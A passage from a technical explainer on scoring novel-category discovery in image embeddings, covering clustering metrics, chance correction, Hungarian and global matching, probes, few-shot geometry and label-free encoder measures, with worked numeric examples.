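Here $\pi(i)$ is the cluster paired with class $i$. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. If there are more clusters than classes, both Hsu and colleagues and Vaze and colleagues count every image in a leftover cluster as an error. (Tests that mix known and novel classes raise a further question, namely whether to pair the two groups together or separately.)

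*Normalised mutual information* (NMI) needs no pairing. It starts from the *entropy* of the true classes $U$, which measures how uncertain one is about the class of a random image:

$$H(U) = -\sum_i \frac{a_i}{N} \ln \frac{a_i}{N}$$

The entropy of the clusters, $H(V)$, has the same form with $b_j$ in place of $a_i$. The *mutual information* is the amount by which knowing an image's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its class:

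$$I(U;V) = \sum_{i,j} \frac{n_{ij}}{N} \ln \frac{N\, n_{ij}}{a_i b_j}$$

Dividing by an average of the two entropies puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{I(U;V)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(U) + H(V)\right]}$$

This version uses the arithmetic mean, as Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues did. Hsu and colleagues used the geometric mean, $\sqrt{H(U)H(V)}$, as did Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*. The two versions give the same value when the entropies are equal and can otherwise differ noticeably. All NMI values below use the arithmetic mean unless otherwise noted.

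The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) looks at pairs of images. It counts the pairs that share both a class and a cluster, then subtracts the number one would expect by chance:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2} - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2} + \sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}\right] - E}, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom{N}{2}}$$

*Adjusted mutual information* (AMI) makes the same kind of correction to NMI:

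$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I(U;V) - \mathbb{E}[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(U) + H(V)\right] - \mathbb{E}[I]}$$

The expected value $\mathbb{E}[I]$ is the average mutual information over random groupings with the same class and cluster sizes. ARI and AMI are 1 for a perfect match and average 0 for random groupings, so they can be negative.

### Thirty images

Suppose three novel classes, A, B and C, have ten images each. One cluster holds all of A, and the other two each hold five images of B and five of C. The features separate A perfectly but don't distinguish B from C at all.

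The best pairing of clusters with classes matches all ten images of A, five of B and five of C, so ACC is $20/30 = 0.667$. The three equal classes have an entropy of $\ln 3 = 1.099$, and so do the clusters. The A cluster leaves no uncertainty about the class. Each of the other 20 images is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, which leaves an uncertainty of $\ln 2 = 0.693$. The mutual information is $1.099 - \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.693 = 0.637$, and NMI is $0.637 / 1.099 = 0.579$.

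ARI is based on the number of pairs that share both a class and a cluster. A contributes 45 such pairs and each of the four groups of five contributes 10, for a total of 85. Of the 435 pairs overall, 135 share a class and 135 share a cluster, so the number expected to share both by chance is $135 \times 135 / 435 = 41.9$. ARI is therefore $(85 - 41.9)/(135 - 41.9) = 0.463$. For AMI, the expected mutual information is 0.075, and the score is 0.549.

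The table compares this result with three other ways of grouping the same images:

| Grouping | ACC | NMI | ARI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone; B and C mixed in two clusters | 0.667 | 0.579 | 0.463 | 0.549 |
| A alone; B and C together in one cluster | 0.667 | 0.734 | 0.554 | 0.722 |
| Each class split into two pure clusters of five | 0.500 | 0.760 | 0.525 | 0.719 |
| Every image in its own cluster | 0.100 | 0.488 | 0 | 0 |

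The ACC of 0.667 here comes from one perfectly clustered class and two that are completely confused, rather than from partial success on every class. With two equally sized classes and two clusters, ACC cannot fall below 0.5, because if one way of matching clusters to classes gets fewer than half the images right, the other gets more than half.

The scores also rank mistakes differently. Splitting every class in two gives a lower ACC than confusing B with C, although a person could repair the split by looking at one image from each pure cluster. NMI, ARI and AMI are higher for the split than for the grouping that mixes B and C in two clusters. When B and C share a single cluster instead, NMI is still higher for the split, but ARI and AMI are slightly lower. The split seems to deserve the higher score when judging whether features separate novel classes, while ACC suits a user who needs exactly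 one cluster per class.

### Correcting for chance

Putting every image in its own cluster reveals nothing about the classes, but the NMI of this grouping is 0.488, not far below the 0.579 of a grouping that found class A. Normalizing by the geometric mean instead of the arithmetic mean raises the NMI of the single-image clusters to 0.568 and nearly eliminates the difference. Their ARI and AMI are both 0.

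The same problem affects less extreme groupings. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009) compared random groupings with a fixed "true" one in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*. In one experiment, they took 30 data points from five true clusters and generated 10,000 random groupings for each number of clusters from 2 to 10. The average NMI rose steadily with the number of clusters, while the average ARI stayed close to 0. NMI's bias toward more clusters was strongest when there were few data points per cluster, which led Vinh and colleagues to propose adjusted versions of the information scores.

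The eBay products show how much this can matter. The held-out half of that collection has 60,502 photographs of 11,316 products, or about five per product. If all products and all clusters were the same size, a random grouping into the right number of clusters would have an NMI of about 0.82, and putting every photograph in its own cluster would give about 0.92. Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues reported 0.906 for their method and 0.895 for the best earlier one. On a scale where a random grouping counts as 0 and a perfect one as 1, these nearly perfect-looking scores would be roughly 0.48 and 0.41. Chance contributed far less to the same method's much lower NMI of 0.649 on cars, because each car model had about 80 photographs.

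Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, trace the bias to two sources. They treat mutual information as the amount by which a message giving the true labels gets shorter when the receiver already knows the clusters. The receiver also needs the table of counts $n_{ij}$, and the first source of bias is that ordinary mutual information leaves out the table's length. When every image has its own cluster, the table gives the class of every image, so knowing the clusters saves nothing, yet ordinary mutual information takes its maximum value. Their *reduced mutual information* includes the length of the table and gives this grouping 0. It can be slightly negative when using the clusters would make the message longer, as *Mutual information and the encoding of contingency tables* (2024) explains.

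Jerdee and colleagues also object to dividing by the average entropy, because it depends on the clusters as well as the true classes and so can change which grouping scores higher. In the first two rows of the table, mixing B and C in two clusters and putting them together in one give the same information about the classes, 0.637, but NMI is 0.155 higher with the single cluster because its entropy is lower. They would divide by the entropy of the true classes alone. Doing that without also fixing the first problem would make the measure worse, since 30 separate clusters would then get a perfect 1.

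They also criticise AMI because most of the random groupings it averages over spread each class evenly across the clusters, which real groupings seldom do. In their experiments, though, AMI and the reduced score gave fairly similar results. The task was to find communities in simulated graphs of linked nodes, not to group images, but the scores are calculated the same way in both cases because they depend only on the two sets of labels. AMI or ARI is therefore a much safer choice than plain NMI for novel classes, especially when there are many classes with few images each.

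### One large class and two small ones

Unequal class sizes can distort k-means clustering as well as the scores. Suppose one novel class has 1,000 images, half at −1 and half at 1 along some direction. Two other classes, far away from it, have ten images each and lie 4 units apart. With $k = 3$, the true grouping has a total squared distance of 1,000, all of it from the large class. Splitting the large class and merging the two small ones reduces the total to 80. The wrong grouping is therefore better by the k-means criterion, even though the two small classes are farther apart than the two halves of the large one.

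Now suppose another algorithm keeps the large class together but still merges the two small ones. Despite this failure, ACC is 0.990, ARI is 0.997 and AMI is 0.934. The failure lowers AMI the most, which fits the advice in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2016) to use ARI when the true classes are large and equal in size, and AMI when the sizes are unequal and some classes are small. Lowe and colleagues chose AMI because half of their datasets are unbalanced. In their insect collection, the most common class has 782.5 times as many images as the rarest. Their findings would have been the same with ARI.

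The AMI in this example is 0.934 even though the small classes are merged into one cluster. Averaging accuracy over classes instead of images would give 0.667, because the merged cluster can be paired with only one of the small classes. This difference matters for species discovery, where the rare classes may be the interesting ones.

### Preparing the vectors

K-means depends on distances, so rescaling the vectors can change the clusters. Among the vectors (1, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1), the first is much closer to the third than to the second, so k-means with $k = 2$ puts the first and third together. Dividing each vector by its length, called *L2 normalisation*, makes the first two identical, so they form a cluster instead. Only the direction of each vector then matters. This helps if length reflects something irrelevant, such as contrast, and hurts if the novel classes differ mainly in length.

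*Whitening* rescales the directions so that the whole set of vectors varies equally along each. It prevents a few high-variance directions from dominating the distances, much as the factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ does in Mahalanobis distance. But the vectors may vary a lot along a direction because it separates the classes, and whitening then weakens the most useful signal.

Papers differ in how they process vectors before clustering them. Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues scaled theirs to length 1 after training. Caron and colleagues reduced each vector to 256 numbers, whitened the vectors and then scaled them to length 1. Lowe and colleagues got the best results for most clustering algorithms with UMAP, which shortens each image's vector and is designed to keep neighbouring images close together. They recommend 50 numbers per image, although anything from 5 to 200 worked about equally well.

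UMAP needs no labels, but Lowe and colleagues fitted it separately to each test dataset, so it could adapt to the novel images. The resulting score measures the encoder and UMAP together. Comparing two encoders is fair only if their outputs are prepared in the same way, and a difference between scores from two papers may have nothing to do with the encoders.

### How many clusters?

Many published scores come from runs in which researchers gave the algorithm the true number of classes. Someone sorting photographs of unknown species wouldn't know that number.

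Vaze and colleagues use the known classes to estimate the total number of classes. They run k-means on all the images, labelled and unlabelled, with a trial value of $k$, and compute ACC on the labelled images only. If $k$ is too low, known classes share clusters, and if it is too high, k-means splits them. Either mistake should lower ACC, so they search for the $k$ that gives the highest ACC.

This worked well on collections of everyday objects. The estimates were 9 for a set with 10 classes, 100 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and 109 for 100 ImageNet classes. It was less accurate for classes that look alike, with estimates of 231 for 200 bird species, 230 for 196 car models and 520 for 683 kinds of plant. These tests were also fairly easy, because roughly half or more of the classes had labelled images and the search never went below the number of labelled classes, which was 80 for CIFAR-100.

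The method assumes that the novel classes are about as finely divided as the known ones. Vaze and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the labels define the system of categories. The same car photographs could be sorted by manufacturer, model or variant, and it is impossible to tell from the images alone which is correct.

Estimates of the number of classes can be far off when made without labels. One algorithm in the study by Lowe and colleagues starts with every image in its own cluster and merges the closest clusters until the remaining ones are farther apart than a set threshold. With a supervised encoder and a threshold chosen on ImageNet, it found 257 clusters in a test set with 1,000 ImageNet classes, 436 in images of 10,000 plant and animal species, and 748 in photographs of house numbers, which have ten classes, the digits 0 to 9.

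Some of these errors may come from how people defined the classes. The plant and animal photographs have labels at seven levels, from kingdom to species. Lowe and colleagues measured how much of the information in the labels at each level the clusters captured, after correcting for chance. The share was high for kingdom, phylum and class, but no encoder captured more than 10% for species. A few hundred clusters are far too few for 10,000 species but might match broader groups quite well.

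The true number of classes may not be the best number of clusters if the goal is not to recover those classes. Caron and colleagues trained a network by repeatedly clustering its feature vectors and using the clusters as labels for the next round. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, 10,000 clusters worked better than 1,000. They measured how well the network later recognised objects in a different collection, so this result is weak evidence about how many clusters to use when scoring novel classes.

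### Scoring clusters without labels

ACC, NMI, ARI and AMI all require the true classes. The *silhouette score* uses only the vectors and the clusters. For image $i$, let $u_i$ be the average distance to the other images in its cluster and $v_i$ the average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. The score is the average

$$S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{v_i - u_i}{\max(u_i, v_i)}$$

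The silhouette score is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart, around 0 when they overlap, and negative when many images are closer to another cluster than to their own.

Tight clusters may not match the classes of interest. The poorer encoder from the stag example represents only the background. If reindeer and grizzlies both appear equally often in foliage and on snow, it puts every foliage picture at (−1, 0) and every snow picture at (1, 0). K-means finds two clusters with no spread, so $u_i = 0$ and $v_i = 2$ for every image, and the silhouette score is a perfect 1. But NMI is 0, because each cluster contains equal numbers of both animals.

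Clusters of house-number images had silhouette scores about as high as those of other datasets, but they agreed very poorly with the digit labels. With one contrastively trained encoder, the AMI was 0.85 on handwritten digits and only 0.14 on house numbers. Lowe and colleagues looked at the clusters and found that they followed the colour and font of the digits more than which digit was shown.

Lowe and colleagues found a strong rank correlation between silhouette and AMI across all their datasets and encoders, particularly when they computed silhouette after UMAP. They conclude that silhouette can be a good substitute for AMI when no labels exist, but advise checking it against a small labelled sample. They also found that the correlation breaks down for untrained networks.

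A correlation across many datasets may mostly show that some datasets are easier to cluster than others. It doesn't establish that the silhouette score can be used to choose the better of two encoders for one new dataset. In the same study, the supervised encoders had the highest silhouette scores by a margin of 0.25 to 0.3, but on datasets far removed from ImageNet, clusters from the self-supervised encoders (apart from one type that needs further training) agreed better with the true classes, by an average of 4.1 points of AMI. Someone who chose an encoder for tumour images by silhouette score alone could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

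## Neighbours, linear probes and class geometry

K-means can fail to separate classes that are easy to tell apart. Suppose two novel classes have feature vectors with two numbers, x and y. Each class has 1,000 vectors spaced evenly along a line from x = −10 to x = 10. One line is at y = 1 and the other at y = −1, so the sign of y identifies the class without error. With two clusters, k-means instead cuts both lines in half at x = 0, because this gives an average squared distance to the nearest centre of 9.3, against 33.3 for the correct grouping. Each cluster then holds half of each class, so NMI is 0.

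Other measures avoid this problem because they don't require an algorithm to find the clusters. They need different numbers of labels, and they give very different results for these two lines.

### Counting neighbours

*Nearest-neighbour agreement* looks at the $k$ vectors closest to each image and averages the share that belong to the same class:

$$A_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\text{number of the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } i \text{ in the class of } i}{k}$$

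Here $k$ is the number of neighbours, not clusters. The measure involves no training, so it needs a label for every test image only for scoring. Gerritz, Dyballa and Zucker (2024) adopted it in *Zero-Shot Generalization Across Architectures for Visual Classification* because NMI after k-means penalises classes that are separable but spread out. They set $k$ to the number of images in each class.

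On the two lines, that choice of $k$ brings the problem back:

| Neighbours counted ($k$) | 10 | 100 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The lines are 2 units apart, and each holds about 50 vectors per unit. Even a vector at the end of a line has about 100 neighbours on its own line that are closer than any vector on the other line. With $k$ = 1,000, the neighbourhood covers roughly ten units of both lines, and agreement is barely above chance. A small $k$ therefore tests whether images of a class lie next to each other, while a $k$ as large as the class tests something closer to compactness.

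*Recall at k*, common in metric learning, is the share of images with at least one image of the same class among their $k$ nearest neighbours. It suits image search, where a user needs one good match among the first few results. Recall never falls as $k$ grows, and on the two lines it is always 1. It can also be high by chance, since with random vectors and five equally large classes, recall at 10 would be about $1 - 0.8^{10} = 0.89$.

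### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained with labels on frozen feature vectors. On the two lines, a probe can classify every vector correctly without using x. Real networks show similar gaps between NMI and probe accuracy. Dyballa and colleagues measured an NMI of only 0.04 for one network's vectors of five flower classes, but a probe trained on 500 labelled images reached 67% accuracy on new images.

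A probe's accuracy is evidence about the encoder only when it is measured on images the probe was not trained on. Barring special alignments, a linear classifier can split a set of points in any way if the number of points is at most one more than the number of dimensions. With 768-dimensional vectors, for example, a probe could fit 500 training images perfectly even if their labels were shuffled.

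The way researchers fit the probe also matters. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, compared 260 vision models. On CIFAR-100, the ratio of the largest to the smallest spread of a model's vectors across directions correlated at 0.33 with the accuracy of a least-squares probe, but at 0.04 with that of a nearest-neighbour classifier. They concluded that the apparent link came mostly from the numerical behaviour of least squares.

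High linear-probe accuracy on new images is evidence that a linear rule learned from labels can separate the classes, but it doesn't show that an algorithm without labels would discover them. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is missing. If one class clusters at two opposite corners of a square and another class at the other two, a straight line can classify at most three corners correctly, even though every vector's nearest neighbours share its class.

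### A few labels and the nearest mean

A probe may need hundreds of labels, but *nearest-mean classification* can work with very few. It averages the $m$ labelled vectors of each class, then assigns each new image to the class with the nearest average.

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, tried this on a network trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes. They tested every pair among 1,000 other classes, such as coatis and numbats, from a larger version of ImageNet. Accuracy averaged 98.6% with five labelled images per class and 92.0% with one. An untrained network averaged about 56% with five.

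These numbers are for choices between two classes, where guessing gives 50%. An average error of 1.4% means that a typical image is closer to the wrong class mean in about 14 of its 999 comparisons. Picking the image's class from all 1,000 novel classes would be much harder.

On the two lines, nearest-mean classification improves slowly as labelled examples are added. When they are drawn at random, its accuracy is about 0.59 with five per class, 0.74 with 100 and 0.92 with 1,000. The true means lie directly opposite each other, but averages of a few vectors usually fall at different values of x, which tilts the boundary. A linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the two classes' labelled examples finds the exact boundary from five per class in about 99% of draws, so the nearest-mean rule's errors come from how it uses the labels rather than from a lack of information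 in them. On real features, however, Sorscher and colleagues found that other common rules did no better than the nearest mean when labels were few.

### Spread relative to distance

*Class-distance normalised variance* compares the spread of two classes with the distance between them. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, define it for classes $a$ and $b$ as

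$$V_{ab} = \frac{\text{Var}_a + \text{Var}_b}{2 \lVert \mu_a - \mu_b \rVert^2}$$

where $\mu_a$ is the mean vector of class $a$ and $\text{Var}_a$ is the average squared distance of its vectors from that mean. Each of the two lines has a variance of $20^2/12 = 33.3$, and the squared distance between their means is 4, so $V = 66.7/8 = 8.3$. Compact, well-separated classes have values near 0. The calculation uses the labels of all the test images but trains nothing.

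Galanti, György and Hutter argue that a network trained on many classes, with small values between them, should also have small values between novel classes, and that a few labels are then enough to tell the novel classes apart. They assume that the known and novel classes are random draws from the same source, which would not hold for a wildlife camera moved to another continent. Their follow-up, *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022), drops some other assumptions and bounds the few-label error directly, but they describe these bounds as typically loose.

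A small value is good evidence that the nearest mean will work. A large one is hard to interpret, because the measure counts spread in every direction, including those that have no bearing on the choice between the two classes. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, therefore use a directional version:

$$\tilde{V}_{ab} = \frac{u^\top \Sigma_a u}{\lVert \mu_a - \mu_b \rVert^2}$$

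Here $\Sigma_a$ is the covariance matrix of class $a$, and $u$ is the unit vector pointing from one class mean to the other. Only spread in the direction of $u$ counts, so the value for the two parallel lines is 0. The paper's ordinary version leaves out the factor 2 and would give 16.7 instead of 8.3. If the class means are known exactly, nearest-mean classification between two classes has an error of at most $4\tilde{V}$. With few labels, the bound gains terms that grow with the ordinary variance and shrink as $m$ rises. This fits the two lines, where the error vanishes only with a great many labels.

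Luthra and colleagues trained networks with four self-supervised methods and tracked both versions of the measure. The directional value started between about 0.5 and 2 and fell to between about 0.03 and 0.13. The ordinary value fell only modestly and sometimes rose for a while. The networks apparently trained on unlabelled images of the same classes being measured, so this is weaker evidence about classes missing from training altogether.

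### What makes a class easy to learn from a few examples?

Sorscher and colleagues worked out which geometric properties determine the error of nearest-mean classification. For test images of class $a$, the predicted error is $H(\text{SNR}_a)$, where $H$ is the share of a bell curve that lies more than that many standard deviations above its mean. A signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 gives 50% errors, 1 gives 16% and 2 gives 2%. The ratio is

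$$\text{SNR}_a = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{S + B/m}{\sqrt{(1/D_a + O_b + O_{ab})/m + O_a}}$$

The terms are as follows:

- The *signal* $S$ is the squared distance between the two class means, divided by the variance of class $a$. If both classes have the same variance, $S = 1/V$.
- The *bias* $B$ is the variance of class $b$ divided by that of class $a$, minus 1.
- The *dimension* $D_a$ is roughly the number of directions in which class $a$ varies. If $\lambda_i$ is its variance along its $i$-th main axis, $D_a = (\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$. Equal spread in ten directions gives 10.
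- The *signal–noise overlaps* $O_a$ and $O_b$ measure how much each class varies along the line between the means.
- The *noise–noise overlap* $O_{ab}$ measures how much the two classes vary in the same directions. Sorscher and colleagues leave it out of their main formula, but *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, which applies the theory to the brain, includes it.

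For the parallel lines, $S = 1/8.3 = 0.12$, $B = 0$, $D_a = 1$ and $O_a = O_b = 0$. Both classes vary in the same direction, so $O_{ab} = 1$. With five labels per class, the formula predicts an accuracy of 0.54, a little below the actual 0.59. Spreading the same variance equally over 100 directions, all at right angles to the line between the means, raises the predicted accuracy to 0.83 without changing the signal or the normalised variance. With many directions, random differences largely cancel out in distance comparisons, so a class can be widely spread and still be easy to learn.

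The bias term explains why a classifier can be much more accurate on one class than on the other. Given one labelled image per class, a network distinguishing prairie gentians from plumbagos correctly classified 87% of the prairie gentians but only 44% of the plumbagos, which is worse than guessing. The boundary tends to shift towards the class with more variation, so more of that class's images are misclassified as the other.

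With more labels, the terms divided by $m$ shrink towards zero, leaving only the overlap $O_a$. In that limit the ratio equals $1/(2\sqrt{\tilde{V}})$, so the theory depends on the same directional quantity, $\tilde{V}$, as the guarantee from Luthra and colleagues. Their guarantee is much looser. For $\tilde{V} = 0.05$ it allows an error rate of up to 20%, while the formula, which assumes a bell-shaped spread, predicts about 1%.

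The predictions closely matched the errors that Sorscher and colleagues measured on pairs of novel classes. Known and novel classes had broadly similar geometry, although the known ones had a slightly stronger signal. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* applies the theory outside vision, to study how well a few examples define a category in the embeddings of Llama-3-8B.

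### Absent, present or dominant

A low clustering score can have two quite different causes. The encoder may have discarded the information that separates the classes, or the information may be there while something else accounts for most of the variation. The table contrasts both with the compact clusters that k-means looks for:

| Information about the class | Example | K-means | Linear probe | Normalised variance |
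|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Reindeer and grizzlies on bare rock, both at (0, 0) in the poorer encoder | Fails | Fails | No finite value |
| Present but not dominant | The parallel lines | Fails | Succeeds | 8.3 |
| Arranged in compact clusters | The same lines, shortened to run from x = −0.5 to 0.5 | Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.02 |

Collecting labels solves the problem in the middle row but not in the top row, where the feature vectors coincide. For category discovery without labels, however, the two cases can look the same.

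A network can compute a property perfectly even when that property explains little of the variance in its feature vectors. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned two yes-or-no properties of its inputs, an easy one that was a simple linear function of the input and a hard one that was a complicated function. The network got both right on all new inputs, but in its last feature layer the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. The first several principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance, showed clear clusters for the easy property and little trace of the hard one. K-means would probably have found only the easy property.

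The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn simple properties first, and it narrowed when researchers trained the network on the hard property before the easy one. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), properties that were rarer in the training data also explained less variance than equally difficult common ones, although accuracy was again perfect. These networks had labels for every property, so the experiments don't show what happens to novel classes, but they do show that the variance a property explains is a poor guide to what a network has learned.

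### Judging an encoder without labels

Someone choosing an encoder for unlabelled photographs can't run a probe or compute a class mean. Several measures use the feature vectors alone. The best known is *effective rank*, which Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, proposed for self-supervised networks:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

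The $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the table of feature vectors. Each singular value measures how far the vectors extend in one direction. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while values of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.2. A low effective rank is a sign of *dimensional collapse*, in which the vectors use few of the available directions.

Garrido and colleagues tested 110 models trained with five methods. Choosing training settings by effective rank gave nearly the same accuracy as choosing them with labels, including on datasets the models were not trained on. However, they found that a high rank was necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and they advise using rank only to compare runs of the same method.

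No measure of this kind can take into account which classes the user cares about. The two parallel lines have an effective rank of 1.5 out of a possible 2. If the classes were "left half" and "right half" instead of "upper line" and "lower line", k-means would separate them perfectly, but the effective rank would still be 1.5.

The 2026 comparison by Arputharaj and colleagues found effective rank to be a weak guide across different kinds of model. *Intrinsic dimension* was the most reliable measure overall, although its link with accuracy was clearly stronger than that of effective rank on only three of six datasets. It estimates how many numbers one would need to describe a vector's position among its near neighbours, using the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each vector to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours:

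$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln(r_2(i)/r_1(i))}$$

In a space of many dimensions, the second neighbour is typically only slightly farther away than the nearest, which makes the estimate large. These are the rank correlations of each measure with the accuracy of a linear probe:

| Dataset | Effective rank | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 0.24 | −0.60 |
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 0.22 | −0.63 |
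| Food-101 (dishes) | 0.38 | −0.37 |
| Flowers-102 (flower species) | 0.09 | −0.76 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | 0.46 | −0.18 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.42 | −0.21 |

Effective rank performed much better within a single family of networks, with significant correlations in 23 of 24 combinations of family and dataset. Some of this correlation may only reflect model size, since longer feature vectors allow a higher rank. In the RegNet family, the correlation on CIFAR-100 was 0.90, but it was −0.54 when effective rank was divided by vector length. Among ResNets, intrinsic dimension had no significant correlation with accuracy on four of the six datasets. A third measure, of how evenly the vectors spread over a sphere, worked well for self-supervised models on most datasets but not for supervised ones.

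The link between low intrinsic dimension and high accuracy need not contradict Sorscher and colleagues' finding that high dimension helps, because the two results use different measures of dimension. A curve that winds through many directions has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but can have a high effective rank or $D_a$. The benefit of a high $D_a$ also fades as labels accumulate, and the 2026 comparison fitted its probes to full training sets. Low-dimensional curved surfaces would also help explain why most clustering algorithms tested by Lowe and colleagues worked best after UMAP, which can follow curves.

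For novel classes, this evidence is indirect. Both comparisons tested models on new datasets without checking that the classes were new, and ImageNet was in the training data of most of the 260 models. Both also used accuracy with labels as the standard, so they don't show whether a high effective rank or a low intrinsic dimension predicts good clusters. *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning* (2025) gives more direct evidence from visual puzzles whose rules were missing from training. Geometric properties of the feature vectors predicted how well four kinds of network generalised. The results also suggest that networks force unfamiliar rules into the directions they learned for familiar ones.

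## Matching clusters to classes when known and novel are mixed

When one unlabelled set mixes known and novel classes, as in generalized category discovery, ACC depends on the rule for pairing the system's outputs with the true classes. Researchers have used several rules, which can give very different scores. Wang and colleagues scored one network's predictions under two rules, and its accuracy on novel classes was 38.26% under the usual rule and 12.63% under a stricter one.

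For each image, a system outputs only a cluster number, such as 7. The numbers for novel classes are arbitrary because the system had no labels for those classes. Putting all the reindeer in cluster 7 and all the grizzlies in cluster 8 is as good as the reverse, so a scorer has to work out which cluster stands for which class.

Whether known classes need matching depends on the system. Ordinary k-means numbers all its clusters arbitrarily, so its clusters must be matched even to known classes. But many recent systems train a classifier with one output per class, and the labelled images fix the meaning of the known outputs. If stag is a known class and such a system assigns an image to the stag output, it has predicted "stag", and we can check that prediction without any matching.

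### How Hungarian matching works

Hungarian matching, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best pairing for ACC from a table of how many images of each class landed in each output. Trying every pairing is hopeless for a large set. For the 683 plant species of the Herbarium 19 collection, the number of possible pairings has more than 1,600 digits. Always taking the largest remaining count is fast but can go wrong:

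| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 50 | 45 |
| Output 2 | 40 | 5 |

Taking the 50 first leaves only the 5, for a total of 55. The other pairing gives 45 + 40 = 85.

The Hungarian method first replaces each count with its shortfall from the largest count in its row, which gives 0 and 5 in the first row and 0 and 35 in the second. It then subtracts each column's smallest entry from every entry in that column, which leaves 0 and 0 in the first row and 0 and 30 in the second. Every pairing uses each row and each column exactly once, so these steps shift all the totals equally and don't change which pairing is best. No entry is negative, so a pairing with only zeros must be the best. In this example, that pairing matches output 1 to class B and output 2 to class A.

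In a larger table the zeros may not allow a complete pairing at first. The algorithm then covers all the zeros using as few rows and columns as possible and finds the smallest uncovered entry. It subtracts this number from every uncovered entry, adds it to every entry covered twice, and looks for a complete pairing again.

### Separate matching and global matching

Vaze and colleagues found that public code for novel class discovery used the true labels to split the images into known and novel classes, then ran the matching separately on each group. They call this the task-aware protocol. It is flawed because the same cluster can be matched to a known class in one group and a novel class in the other.

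Suppose dogs are known and cats are novel, with 100 photographs of each. Cluster 1 holds 90 dogs and 80 cats, and cluster 2 holds the other 10 dogs and 20 cats. Matching clusters to classes separately for known and novel photographs pairs cluster 1 with both dogs and cats, so accuracy is 90% on dogs and 80% on cats, even though the system barely distinguishes the two. Putting all 200 photographs in one cluster would give 100% accuracy on both.

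*Global matching* matches clusters to classes only once, for known and novel classes together. Cluster 1 must now be either dogs or cats. Calling it dogs makes 90 + 20 = 110 photographs correct and calling it cats makes 80 + 10 = 90, so it counts as dogs. Accuracy is then 90% on dogs, 20% on cats and 55% overall. Vaze and colleagues introduced this rule for generalized category discovery, where it is now the most common one.

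Global matching maximises only overall accuracy, so accuracy on known and novel classes can change in unexpected ways. Vaze and colleagues tried a version of k-means that keeps every labelled image in the cluster of its class. On CIFAR-100, it raised novel accuracy from 56.6% to 66.5% but lowered known accuracy from 78.3% to 76.2%, although the labels should have helped most with the known classes. They attributed the drop to the matching, which had assigned some clean clusters to novel classes. Under separate matching, both accuracies improved. For this reason, *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (2023) treats overall accuracy as the most important measure.

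### Twelve correct or ninety?

Vaze and colleagues illustrate the matching with four images, two from a known class 1 and two from a novel class 2. A model puts the class 1 images in output 2 and the class 2 images in output 1. After matching swaps the output numbers, the accuracy is 100%, which is fair if the outputs are anonymous clusters.

*Class-incremental Novel Class Discovery* (2022) points out that a classifier that calls every known image novel and every novel image known can score 100%, the same as a correct one. For networks that learn the known classes first and discover novel ones later, the paper proposes a rule that counts a novel image as an error if it is predicted to be known. According to Wang and colleagues, the rule determines which class each novel output represents by using training images that are all novel, so it doesn't settle how to score a set that mixes known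 and novel images.

Wang and colleagues use the term *semantic mismapping* for any assignment that gives a known output to a class other than its own. These are the counts in their main example, with stags and reindeer standing in for their unnamed classes:

| | Stags (known) | Reindeer (novel) |
|---|---|---|
| Stag output | 7 | 46 |
| Novel output | 44 | 5 |

Global matching swaps the meanings of the two outputs because it then counts 46 + 44 = 90 images as correct, compared with 7 + 5 = 12 if the stag output keeps its meaning. Those 90 images are 46 reindeer that the system called stags and 44 stags that it failed to recognise.

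The figure of 90 would mislead someone who relies on the system to find stags, because its stag output contains mostly reindeer. But the system did keep most of the reindeer apart from most of the stags, so 90 is more informative than 12 about whether the feature vectors separate the two classes.

### When changing the labels raises the score

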